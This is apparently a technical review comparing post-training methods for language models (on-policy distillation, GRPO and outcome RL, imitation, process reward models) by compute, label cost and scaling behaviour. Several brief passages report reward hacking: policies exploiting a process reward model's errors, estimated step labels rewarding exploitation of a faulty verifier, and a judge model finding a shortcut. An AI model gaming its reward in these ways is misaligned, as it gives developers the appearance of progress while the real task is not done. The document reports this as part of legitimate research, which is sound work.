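- Thinking Machines estimate the saving in GPU-hours at about 18 times. This matches the ratio of the student's FLOPs alone, so it effectively treats the teacher's scoring as free.
- If both sides also include the 400,000 examples that the student imitated first, the saving shrinks to 3.4 times with free demonstrations and 4.4 times without.

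The larger ratios apply to the pipeline claim from the previous section, where a team already has the partly trained student and wants to know what to add. For the recipe claim, where the team starts with a base model, the saving is about fourfold. All of these ratios depend on the extrapolation, and the real saving would be larger if imitation stalled before 70%, as it may.

The evidence against RL comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, as reported by Thinking Machines. Starting from 55.0% on AIME 2024, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. Distillation scored higher with about a tenth of the compute, but that figure excludes training the teacher.

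The omission is easy to see in the Thinking Machines experiment. They counted FLOPs as if the teacher had 32 billion parameters, but they used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better. At the teacher's real size, the ninefold saving would be about fifteenfold. However, Qwen3-8B is the finished version of Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they were training. Someone had already spent compute turning that base model into a good reasoner, and the experiment passed some of that skill to a second copy.

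### Whether the teacher's own training counts

The argument for leaving out the teacher's training compute is that it has already been used. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, and choosing RL instead doesn't recover the compute that trained it. Comparisons of training signals already treat the base model this way, since nobody counts pre-training compute for either side. If a company trains a large model to sell and also uses it to teach several smaller ones, only a share of the teacher's compute should count toward each student. On the Qwen team's figures, distillation saves about 16,000 GPU-hours per student. If a teacher took 100,000 GPU-hours to train, purely for this purpose, the total savings would exceed its training compute with the seventh student.

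But this reasoning depends on having a suitable teacher. A developer working on the most capable model in the world has none to copy, so anyone who claims that distillation can replace outcome RL there has to explain where the teacher comes from. The teacher's origin also matters to laboratories that want to avoid outcome RL for safety reasons, because if an RL-trained model writes the demonstrations, RL still shaped the behaviour that the student learns to copy.

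In January 2025, DeepSeek released small reasoning models trained to imitate 800,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Thinking Machines report that the Qwen2.5 versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024. For anyone who could download R1, getting a small model that reasons well through imitation took little compute. But DeepSeek first had to create R1, partly through outcome RL, so the small models' scores are not evidence that imitation could have produced the same skill without RL.

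It is sensible to report the teacher's training compute separately, so that readers who already have a teacher can ignore it and those who need one can add it to the total.

### Distillation against RL with the teacher's cost in view

Liu and colleagues provide the most careful compute accounts for on-policy distillation and GRPO. They plotted accuracy against FLOPs for Qwen3 students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and code. Such accounts are rare. Liu and colleagues also had a language model read 406 recent papers on on-policy distillation. Of these, 70 used a teacher at least as large as the student and ran GRPO or a variant of it as a baseline. Three of the 70 reported a compute saving over GRPO as a headline result, and none of the three measured it in FLOPs.

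The first experiments used teachers that other developers had already trained, and left out the compute used for that training. Even so, GRPO usually reached higher accuracy than distillation for the same FLOPs when both methods used eight rollouts. On a set of programming problems, GRPO brought a 4-billion-parameter student to 46.4% accuracy with 0.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOPs). Distillation peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 exaFLOPs with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and at 28.7% after 68.7 exaFLOPs with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

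Part of the problem is the compute needed to run a large teacher. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, GRPO uses 17 billion FLOPs per token, while distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher uses 81 billion. But the student also learned less from the teachers' scores than expected. The researchers selected mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher had solved more than 60% of the time. Such problems should favour distillation, yet GRPO reached higher accuracy on other problems of the same difficulty.

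This seems to conflict with the tenfold saving the Qwen team reported. The number of rollouts may explain some of the difference. When Liu and colleagues cut distillation to one rollout per problem, distilling from an outside teacher did beat GRPO at equal FLOPs on mathematics, where the Qwen team also saw the large gain in AIME scores. The advantage disappeared on code and on mixtures of subjects. Liu and colleagues also note that earlier reports of savings in hours either used different numbers of rollouts for the two methods or did not state the numbers.

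Distillation worked much better when the teacher was a later version of the student. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, which took 10.1 exaFLOPs to reach 33.9%. They then distilled the GRPO-trained model into the original base model. The new student matched the teacher's score after 1.62 exaFLOPs with eight rollouts per problem and after 0.2 with one, which gives the reported 6-fold and 50-fold savings.

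Neither figure is a reduction in compute for a developer who starts with the base model, because producing the teacher requires the GRPO run. The full process takes 10.3 exaFLOPs with one rollout and 11.7 with eight, 2% and 16% more than GRPO alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and ask why anyone would distil a model they already have. One possible reason is that the student can outperform its teacher. In a test with a different model, Olmo-3-7B, the teacher scored 40.0% and the student scored 51%. This was the largest such gain the researchers saw, and they don't know why it happened.

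A stronger reason to distil is to combine several specialists. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on code, for a total of 10.7 exaFLOPs. They then distilled both into a single student, with the mathematics specialist scoring mathematics problems and the code specialist scoring code. That took another 0.55 exaFLOPs, and the student matched both teachers. Counting both stages, this pipeline used 42% fewer FLOPs than a single GRPO run on the mixed problems needed to reach the same accuracy. With four subjects, the reduction was 31.6%.

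This saving counts the teachers' training, so it holds even for a developer who has no teacher. RL accounts for about 95% of the two-subject pipeline's compute, so the result does not show that distillation can work without outcome RL. The saving may be partly due to the settings, because each specialist had its own while the main joint run used one batch size for everything. However, a joint run with a separate batch size for each subject also did worse than the pipeline. The 10.7 exaFLOPs figure is the compute for one mathematics run plus one code run, so it excludes any trial runs used to choose the specialists' settings.

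## Matching supervision: labels, teachers and verifiers

Two training runs can use the same number of FLOPs while one depends on months of expert annotation and the other on a list of correct answers. Matching compute therefore doesn't match the supervision budget, which covers the human labels, demonstrations, teacher outputs, verifiers and environments that a method uses. Training on a token takes the same compute whether the feedback on it came from an expert or a string comparison. The mismatch is usually largest between process-based training and outcome RL, since judging every step takes much more work than comparing a final answer with an answer key.

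### How much information a label carries

Suppose half of a model's eight-step solutions are wrong, and the first mistake is equally likely to fall on any step. A verdict on the final answer carries one bit of information. A label that also marks the first mistake carries 2.5 bits on average, because identifying one of eight steps takes three more bits and only half the solutions contain a mistake.

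A worked demonstration contains far more text than either label. Uesato and colleagues count one to four tokens of supervision per question for RL on final answers and hundreds for imitation. The model might have written many of the demonstration's tokens anyway, so its length overstates how much the model learns from it.

An outcome label also carries less information about early steps as solutions get longer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models a process in which each stage blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor η, so the information in the final result about a step k stages earlier shrinks in proportion to η^k. With η = 0.85, less than 1% is left after 30 stages, so a learner would need over 100 times as many outcome labels to judge that step equally well. Sampling more attempts from the same point helps only up to a limit. If their results have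 a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is worth at most ten independent ones. These results are theoretical, and η would have to be measured for a real model's reasoning.

### The price of 1,000 problems

The following prices are based on assumed labour costs and times. An annotator costs $30 an hour and needs 10 minutes to write a worked solution, 8 minutes to solve a problem and record only the answer, and 4 minutes to find the first mistake in a model's attempt. Process-based training uses three labelled attempts per problem, as Uesato and colleagues did. For some tasks, such as programming, the verifier has to run the model's work, and someone needs 30 minutes per task to write and debug a test.

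| Signal | An answer key exists | Someone must solve each problem | Someone must write a test for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome RL | $0 | $4,000 | $15,000 |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Process-based training on human labels | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Outcome RL is the cheapest signal when the verifier is free and the most expensive when someone has to write tests. In the middle column, its labels cost nearly as much as demonstrations, because the annotator has to solve the problem to produce either one. Counting label tokens therefore understates the work needed to produce a final answer.

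When there is no answer key or usable test, a person has to read every attempt. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that deciding whether such a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. Outcome labels would then cost the same $6,000 as step labels but provide less information.

A teacher model's outputs can be cheaper than any of the human labels. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems for $0.0023 each. That price excludes the cost of the human labels and demonstrations used to train GPT-4o.

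The prices also depend on how often each label is used. An RL run with eight rollouts per problem and five passes over 1,000 problems produces 40,000 rollouts. The $15,000 set of tests can check all of them for about 38 cents per rollout, and developers can reuse it in the next run. Paying people $2 to judge each rollout would cost $80,000. Developers therefore usually pay for labels on a sample of rollouts and train a process reward model to judge the rest.

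A comparison that tests the causal claim should label the same attempts with each signal. One that tests the recipe claim should spend the same amount of money on each signal. When an answer key exists, that money buys far more outcome labels than step labels.

### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues compared reward models on grade-school mathematics without matching the number of attempts or the money spent. Their outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. It trained on 96 sampled solutions per problem, up to 680,000 in total, which a program had labelled. Their process reward model learned from only 1,560 solutions with human labels. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded about a fifth of the labelled data as unreliable. The annotators could see a reference solution,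 so the step labels also relied on worked demonstrations.

At test time, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem and a reward model helped to choose one.

| Training of the policy | Reward model that selects | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on the outcome model's scores | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
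| Imitation, then RL on the process model's scores | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| RL on final answers, no imitation | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| RL on the outcome model's scores, no imitation | Outcome | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The human step labels made almost no difference in the first four rows, where raters disagreed about reasoning errors by several points. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to what the outcome model had learned. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer. The last two rows support this explanation, since using the outcome model's scores as the reward, instead of the final answers, cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels.

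However, the process reward model started from the weights of the outcome reward model, so it had already been trained on all the outcome labels. The experiment therefore measures what 1,560 labelled solutions add to a large supply of free outcome labels. It can't show how the two kinds of label compare when each is used alone.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more step labels and used harder competition problems. Annotators labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, which would cost $150,000 at the $2 per attempt assumed above. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on these labels to produce a process reward model, and on automatically checked answers to produce an outcome reward model. When each model chose among 100 solutions to recent science and mathematics exam questions, the process model's choice was correct 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's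 63.8%. On 500 held-out competition problems, the process model chose from a larger pool of solutions and was correct 78.2% of the time.

The two training sets differed too much for this comparison to test the signals. To get more from the annotators' time, the researchers had mostly shown them convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training the outcome model on such a lopsided set would have caused problems, so they trained it on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem instead. This set was about ten times as large as the process model's and did not overlap with it. Answer checking also marks a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, which may have made the outcome model worse.

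A second experiment removed these differences by replacing the annotators with the large process reward model. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled every set in three ways:

- the large model marked the steps up to the first mistake;
- the large model gave only a verdict on the whole solution;
- a program checked the final answer.

They then trained small reward models on identical solutions, so only the labels differed. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. The large model's verdicts came next, ahead of answer checking. Step labels and verdicts came from the same judge, so the gap between them shows the value of knowing where the mistake is. Answer checking did worse than verdicts because it accepts correct answers with faulty reasoning.

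This is good evidence for a causal claim about labels, but it doesn't show which signal is better value for money, because a team with an answer key could check many more solutions for the price of the step labels. Lightman and colleagues also estimate that labeling the steps of convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling those of randomly selected ones, so a count of labels means little without the rule for choosing solutions.

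Both experiments by Lightman and colleagues compare reward models that select from solutions a model has already written. Neither experiment trained that model with RL, so the results do not show that process-based training produces a better policy. RL would change the model to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit its errors without reasoning any better.

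### Step rewards from worked solutions

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared outcome and process rewards in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can compute). They used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems, with the same settings and number of updates in every run. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for answers much longer than the reference. Test accuracy reached 63.7% with the process reward alone and 53.8% with the outcome reward alone.

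A program computed both rewards, so neither needed new human labels, but they still used different amounts of supervision. The outcome reward used one number per problem, while the process reward used a human-written worked solution. Some or all of the ten-point gap may come from this extra information. A run that imitated the same solutions would have shown how much they help without RL, but the study did not include one.

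The gap also comes from single runs. Mixing process and outcome rewards gave 61.1% at a 9:1 ratio of process to outcome, 57.4% at 1:1 and 49.3% at 1:9. The last mixture scored below outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but random variation between runs could also explain it.

The process reward did not clearly improve the reasoning either. On 45 questions, the researchers rated 22% of the process-trained model's solutions as logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome reward and 56% before any training, although they describe the process-trained model's reasoning as more valid. This model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Its reward counted matching calculations and did not test whether the steps followed from one another. The mixture with nine parts process reward scored 60%, but 45 questions are too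 few to place much weight on any of these figures.

### Step labels estimated from extra rollouts

When answers are known but worked solutions are not, a developer can estimate step labels by sampling. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the main alternative to human annotation. The model continues an unfinished solution many times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer becomes the step's score.

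These labels count against the compute budget. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 4,000-token solution with ten steps, sampling eight continuations from each step, at an average of 2,000 tokens each, generates 160,000 tokens and takes 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. That is more than the 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs the previous section estimated for generating and training on eight rollouts of the same problem in outcome RL. Scoring all eight rollouts this way would take about ten times the compute of outcome RL. At 42 trillion operations per second and $2 per GPU-hour, the labels for one solution still cost only about 3 cents, compared with the $2 assumed for a human annotator.

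A comparison that matches only human labels leaves out the compute used to generate the continuations, as does one that matches training compute but treats the estimated labels as ready-made data. That compute belongs in the total for process-based training, though a developer who reuses the labels for several runs can divide it across those runs.

Estimated labels also differ from human ones because they measure how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, rather than whether the step is correct. In the pen problem from the first section, the model wrote 8 where the correct result was 7. Some continuations might correct the error and still reach the right answer, which would give the faulty step a fairly high score. A correct step early in a hard problem might score near zero because the model rarely reaches the right answer from there.

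Such labels come entirely from final results, so they aren't strictly process-based and, like outcome RL, can reward exploiting a faulty verifier. This matters most for agents. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether an agent's action was correct, so this has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. The paper proposes programs that check each step against a declared description of the operation's inputs and outputs. These checks need no step labels, but writing the descriptions takes engineering time.

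### Step judgements from outcome labels

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes how to train a model to judge solution steps without human step labels or extra continuations. The model reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It receives a reward only if that prediction is right. GRPO then reinforces the whole response, including the step labels. If checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, training will also improve the checking.

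Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on a benchmark that tests finding the first mistake in mathematics solutions. A variant of the model that does not produce long reasoning by default scored 77.7 when trained on outcome labels and 61.7 when trained on labels estimated from continuations. A published judge trained on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5, but it started from a different model, so the result doesn't show that outcome labels are better than human ones.

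The paper derives a condition for this to work:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the judge's written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's internal representation R contains before it starts to reason. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the correct verdict D before reasoning, H_b(P_e) is the binary entropy of the judge's error rate P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the true step labels were known. Suppose the verdict is initially a coin toss, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, H_b(P_e) is about 0.47 bits. If the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If they left 0.6 bits, the bound would be negative and wouldn't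 show that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

Agent tasks are closer to the second case, because an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong action. On these tasks, training raised the reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. In mathematics, too, one older 7-billion-parameter model kept improving at predicting outcomes while its step judgements got worse, probably because it had found a shortcut.

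This method combines features of process and outcome supervision. The judge learns from outcome labels, but a policy trained with it would receive feedback on steps. A fair account would record both facts, along with the starting model, which supplied much of the skill. Training improved step judgements by 13.9 points when the judge wrote out its reasoning, but by 0.7 points when it gave labels alone. When choosing the best of eight solutions, the reasoning model was correct 72.8% of the time before this training and 73.3% after it. As in the work of Lightman and colleagues, nobody trained a policy on the judge's scores, so the effect on process-based training is unknown.

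### Splitting an annotation budget

Developers usually combine imitation with a later stage, so they also need to decide how to divide their labels between the two. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this in more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their later stage was mainly direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The results may not carry over to outcome RL, which generates new rollouts throughout training, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

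The researchers tested training sets of 100 to 20,000 examples on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger sets, it usually helped to make most of the examples preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. If a comparison gives one pipeline a poor split, that pipeline can therefore appear to need four times as much data.

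Spending none of the budget on demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often gave an answer and no reasoning, and DPO alone did not teach it to reason in the required format. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed most of this and improved results on analytical benchmarks by 15 to 20%. The runs without demonstrations still used some indirectly, because the mathematics preference pairs came from a model that had already trained on 1,000 worked solutions, which the stated budget doesn't include.

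Those budgets count examples, so they treat a demonstration and a preference judgement as equally expensive. With GPT-4o, a demonstration actually cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011, a ratio of about 2:1. For human annotators, Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference. When they varied the cost ratio from 10:1 to 1:5, it was still better to spend most of a large budget on preference data unless demonstrations were much cheaper.

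Training costs were small in comparison. The researchers paid about $1.75 per GPU-hour and trained on 10,000 examples in roughly an hour, or about $0.0002 per example. (The paper gives $0.00001, which doesn't follow from those figures.) At this scale, two methods with equal compute could still differ in total cost by nearly as much as their labels differ in cost. With outcome RL and long rollouts, compute would account for more of the cost.

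*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) extends the question to RL with fresh rollouts and to unequal label prices. It reports that a wide range of splits comes within 2 to 10% of the best result, and that this range widens for larger models. It also reports that a small model can be used to find the range, so researchers can choose a reasonable split for each pipeline without searching at full scale. But some reported differences between signals are no larger than this 2 to 10% margin. On the weakest model tested by Yu and colleagues, imitation beats GRPO by only about 5% in relative terms. When the gap is that small, a split that is good enough for building a model may still be too rough for deciding which signal is better.

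## How rankings change with budget, training stage and task length

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, imitation outperformed GRPO on small training sets but levelled off sooner. Comparing two methods at a single matched budget can therefore mislead if their ranking reverses at a larger one.

It helps to separate a method's efficiency, which is how fast its score improves as its budget grows, from its limit, which is the score at which it levels off. A method can have high efficiency and a low limit. Small experiments mostly measure efficiency, but developers with large budgets care more about the limit.

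### A curve for outcome RL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves to outcome RL runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 updates, the researchers measured the pass rate, the share of attempts with a correct answer, on 1,000 problems held out from training. They fitted this formula:

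$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the limit the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A low C_mid and a high B both mean high efficiency.

Two of their runs differed in the maximum length of the model's answers. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With about 32,000 tokens, it gave A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272 GPU-hours. The table shows the formula's results for these values, with an assumed starting pass rate of 30% for both runs.

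| GPU-hours | 14,000-token answers | 32,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 36.1% |
| 20,000 | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.0% |

The run with shorter answers leads by 18 points at 5,000 GPU-hours and trails by 3 points at 100,000. The curves cross at about 34,500 GPU-hours, or between 28,000 and 40,000 for starting rates from 20% to 40%. Measuring compute in FLOPs instead could move the crossing, because one run may use its GPUs more efficiently than the other.

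The limit A describes a whole training recipe on a fixed set of problems, so it can change even when the training signal stays the same. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 just by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. If imitation levelled off at 0.55 on the same problems, its limit would be above outcome RL's at the lower precision and below it at the higher precision.

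### How far early results predict later ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, then continued the run to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction. A larger model, with 17 billion parameters in use per token, also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three runs of the same recipe gave values of A within about 0.015 of each other, so they treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

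These predictions are good, but they began after most of the improvement had happened. According to the fitted curves, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours, and the larger model had made 90% by 16,000 hours. The predictions covered the next 5% and 8% of the gain, respectively, so they are weak evidence that a run's limit can be predicted while the run is still improving quickly.

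The estimated limit also depends on the formula. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when fitted to the same first 50,000 hours, but the run levelled off near 65%.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the saturating curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no limit, on a 14-billion-parameter model. Over the first 200 updates, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then extended training to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the saturating curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but much less so for coding and planning.

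Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose not to estimate performance limits because most of their runs ended before levelling off. They trained small language models on human chess games, then on worked reasoning, and finally with outcome RL on chess puzzles. Predicting human moves is close to imitation, so their experiments also show how the best split of compute between imitation and RL depends on the total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A fixed split would therefore favour one pipeline at small budgets and another at large ones.

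*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) had more success predicting results at much larger budgets, though it studied RL agents in two video games and used no language models. Average game scores extrapolated poorly. The researchers then ranked agents by how often each outscored the others on the same game levels, using the Elo system from chess. Elo ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and predictions held for budgets up to 100 times larger. However, the best model size in one game did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers argue that such scaling laws will not exist for every environment.

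Zheng and colleagues also chose new settings for each budget. The best batch size, the amount of experience used for each update, grew about 2.5-fold in one game and 1.8-fold in the other for every tenfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that small batches performed better early on, but large ones reached a higher limit. Settings that work best in a short trial can therefore limit a method's performance in a longer one.

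Plotting a whole curve from one run causes a similar problem. Imitation runs often lower the learning rate towards the end, so a model saved halfway can be worse than one from a run planned for half the budget. A fair curve for imitation therefore needs separate runs at several budgets. Khatri and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which makes their intermediate scores easier to compare. But they compared RL recipes only with one another, so their curves don't show where imitation or process-based training would level off.

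### The final model or the starting point

Imitation is often used to prepare a model for RL. Its value then depends on how well the model performs after RL, and the score right after imitation can predict that poorly.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. They varied the number of demonstrations, the number of passes over them and the rule for selecting them. They then trained each model with GRPO, with at least four RL runs for each imitation recipe. They tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after RL and reported the best result from several runs and saved versions, which somewhat favours recipes whose results vary widely.

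Repeating the same demonstrations raised scores after imitation but could lower them after RL. Eight passes took four times the compute of two and gave a better imitation score, but the final model was visibly worse. Training on the shortest demonstrations also raised scores quickly, but those models then gained less from RL than models trained on a random selection. Imitation greatly improved Qwen3-4B-Base's score before RL, yet the final model was worse than one that skipped imitation and went straight to RL.

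For example, suppose a test has two problems. Model A always solves the first and never the second, so its average accuracy is 50%. Model B solves the first 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. GRPO can't improve model A, because the model's rollouts all succeed on the first problem and all fail on the second, which leaves no reward signal. It can improve model B, which has an 83% chance of solving the second problem at least once in eight attempts and so gives GRPO something to reinforce.

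Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training examples. The other is pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. In the example, pass@64 is 50% for model A and almost 100% for model B. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the score after RL, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

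| What varied | Model | Score after imitation | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of demonstrations | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of demonstrations | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss doesn't work for choosing between sets of demonstrations, because no single held-out set is fair to models trained on different sets. Measuring pass@64 takes many attempts per problem, but it still uses far less compute than RL runs that last up to five days each.

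The ordinary score is still informative, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.78, but it fails mainly at picking the best candidate. The evidence for the new predictors comes from only two models and only from mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base is missing from the table because its final scores were too similar to rank. Pass@64 can also miss abilities that a model shows less than once in 64 attempts. Shen and colleagues found that RL on hard chess puzzles sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before it.

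Imitation can also prepare a model for distillation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter student imitate 200,000 of its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. It stayed ahead of a student that went straight to distillation, but the second student got no extra training to compensate. The result therefore supports adding an imitation stage to a pipeline, but it doesn't show whether the same budget would help more if used elsewhere.

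A later stage can also undo an earlier one. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL and used it as the student in distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with slightly higher scores. The student fell back to roughly its level before RL, probably because the teacher came from the same family as the student's earlier version and reasoned in much the same way, so copying it token by token overwrote what RL had added.

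A comparison should therefore report two scores for imitation, one immediately after imitation training and one after a shared RL stage. If researchers pick the imitation model with the highest immediate score and then run RL on it, they may underestimate how well the whole pipeline can perform.

### Why imitation errors can compound

Small departures from the demonstrated path matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the demonstrator would reach. In the worst case, one mistake takes the learner into situations that no demonstration covers, and it gets every later step wrong too.

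The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and such a mistake spoils T − t + 1 steps. Adding up all the possible positions gives:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{spoiled steps}]\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The bound grows with the square of the task's length, T. The learner can instead train in situations it has reached itself, with someone supplying the right action in each. If it still makes mistakes at rate ε, but each mistake spoils at most u steps before the learner recovers, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most uεT, which grows linearly with T.

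With one mistake per 1,000 steps, plain imitation spoils at most about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and 368 in a 1,000-step task. A learner that recovers within five steps of a mistake spoils at most 0.5 steps on average in the shorter task and 5 in the longer one.

The second bound depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. If it deletes the only copy of a file it needs, u is as large as the rest of the task, and losses can again grow with the square of the task's length. Imitation can also do better than its worst case, particularly if the demonstrations show mistakes being corrected.

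On-policy distillation, process-based training and outcome RL all give feedback in situations the model has reached itself. They should therefore work better than imitation on long tasks, if the feedback is accurate and the model can get enough of it.

### One reward for a long episode

Outcome RL often yields too little feedback on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result. It completes 60.5% of 50-step tasks but only 0.66% of 500-step tasks. GRPO can learn from a task only if some rollouts succeed and others fail. With eight rollouts per task, this happens on about 98% of the 50-step tasks but only about 5% of the 500-step tasks.

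Each rollout on the long task also takes ten times as many steps. Including failed attempts, the model takes about 83 steps per success on the short task and 76,000 on the long one, or about 920 times as many. The gap may be smaller on real tasks, because models can correct some mistakes and some verifiers give partial credit.

Waiting for long rollouts adds to the problem. If a rollout takes eight hours and each update must wait for it, 60 updates take 20 days, however many GPUs are used. The recipe from Khatri and colleagues reduces the waiting by letting the model keep generating text while its weights change, so some rollouts come partly from older versions of the model. Researchers can also start from a model that already succeeds fairly often, but much of the result may then come from the earlier training.

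Process-based training can update a model before a task ends, but tasks with more steps need more labelling and can have noisier rewards. One version of GRPO weights each step by the sum of its own score and all later scores, so errors in those scores add up. If the errors are independent and equally large, the noise in the first step's weight is ten times as great with 400 steps as with four. Weighting each step only by its own score avoids this, but gives a step no credit for results that show up later.

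### Dense feedback on long answers

On-policy distillation can work less well with long answers, even though the teacher scores every token. Li and colleagues tested it with two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, training the student for 200 updates at each of several maximum answer lengths from 500 to 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Very short answers provided too little feedback. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, results stopped improving or got worse, and training became unstable late in the run.

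In the 15,000-token run, the trouble started when the student became very uncertain about the last tokens of its answers. As training continued, this uncertainty spread towards the beginning, and the teacher's uncertainty spread in a similar way. This is probably because, as the student's answer gets longer, it contains more text the teacher would never have written, so the teacher gets worse at judging the next token.

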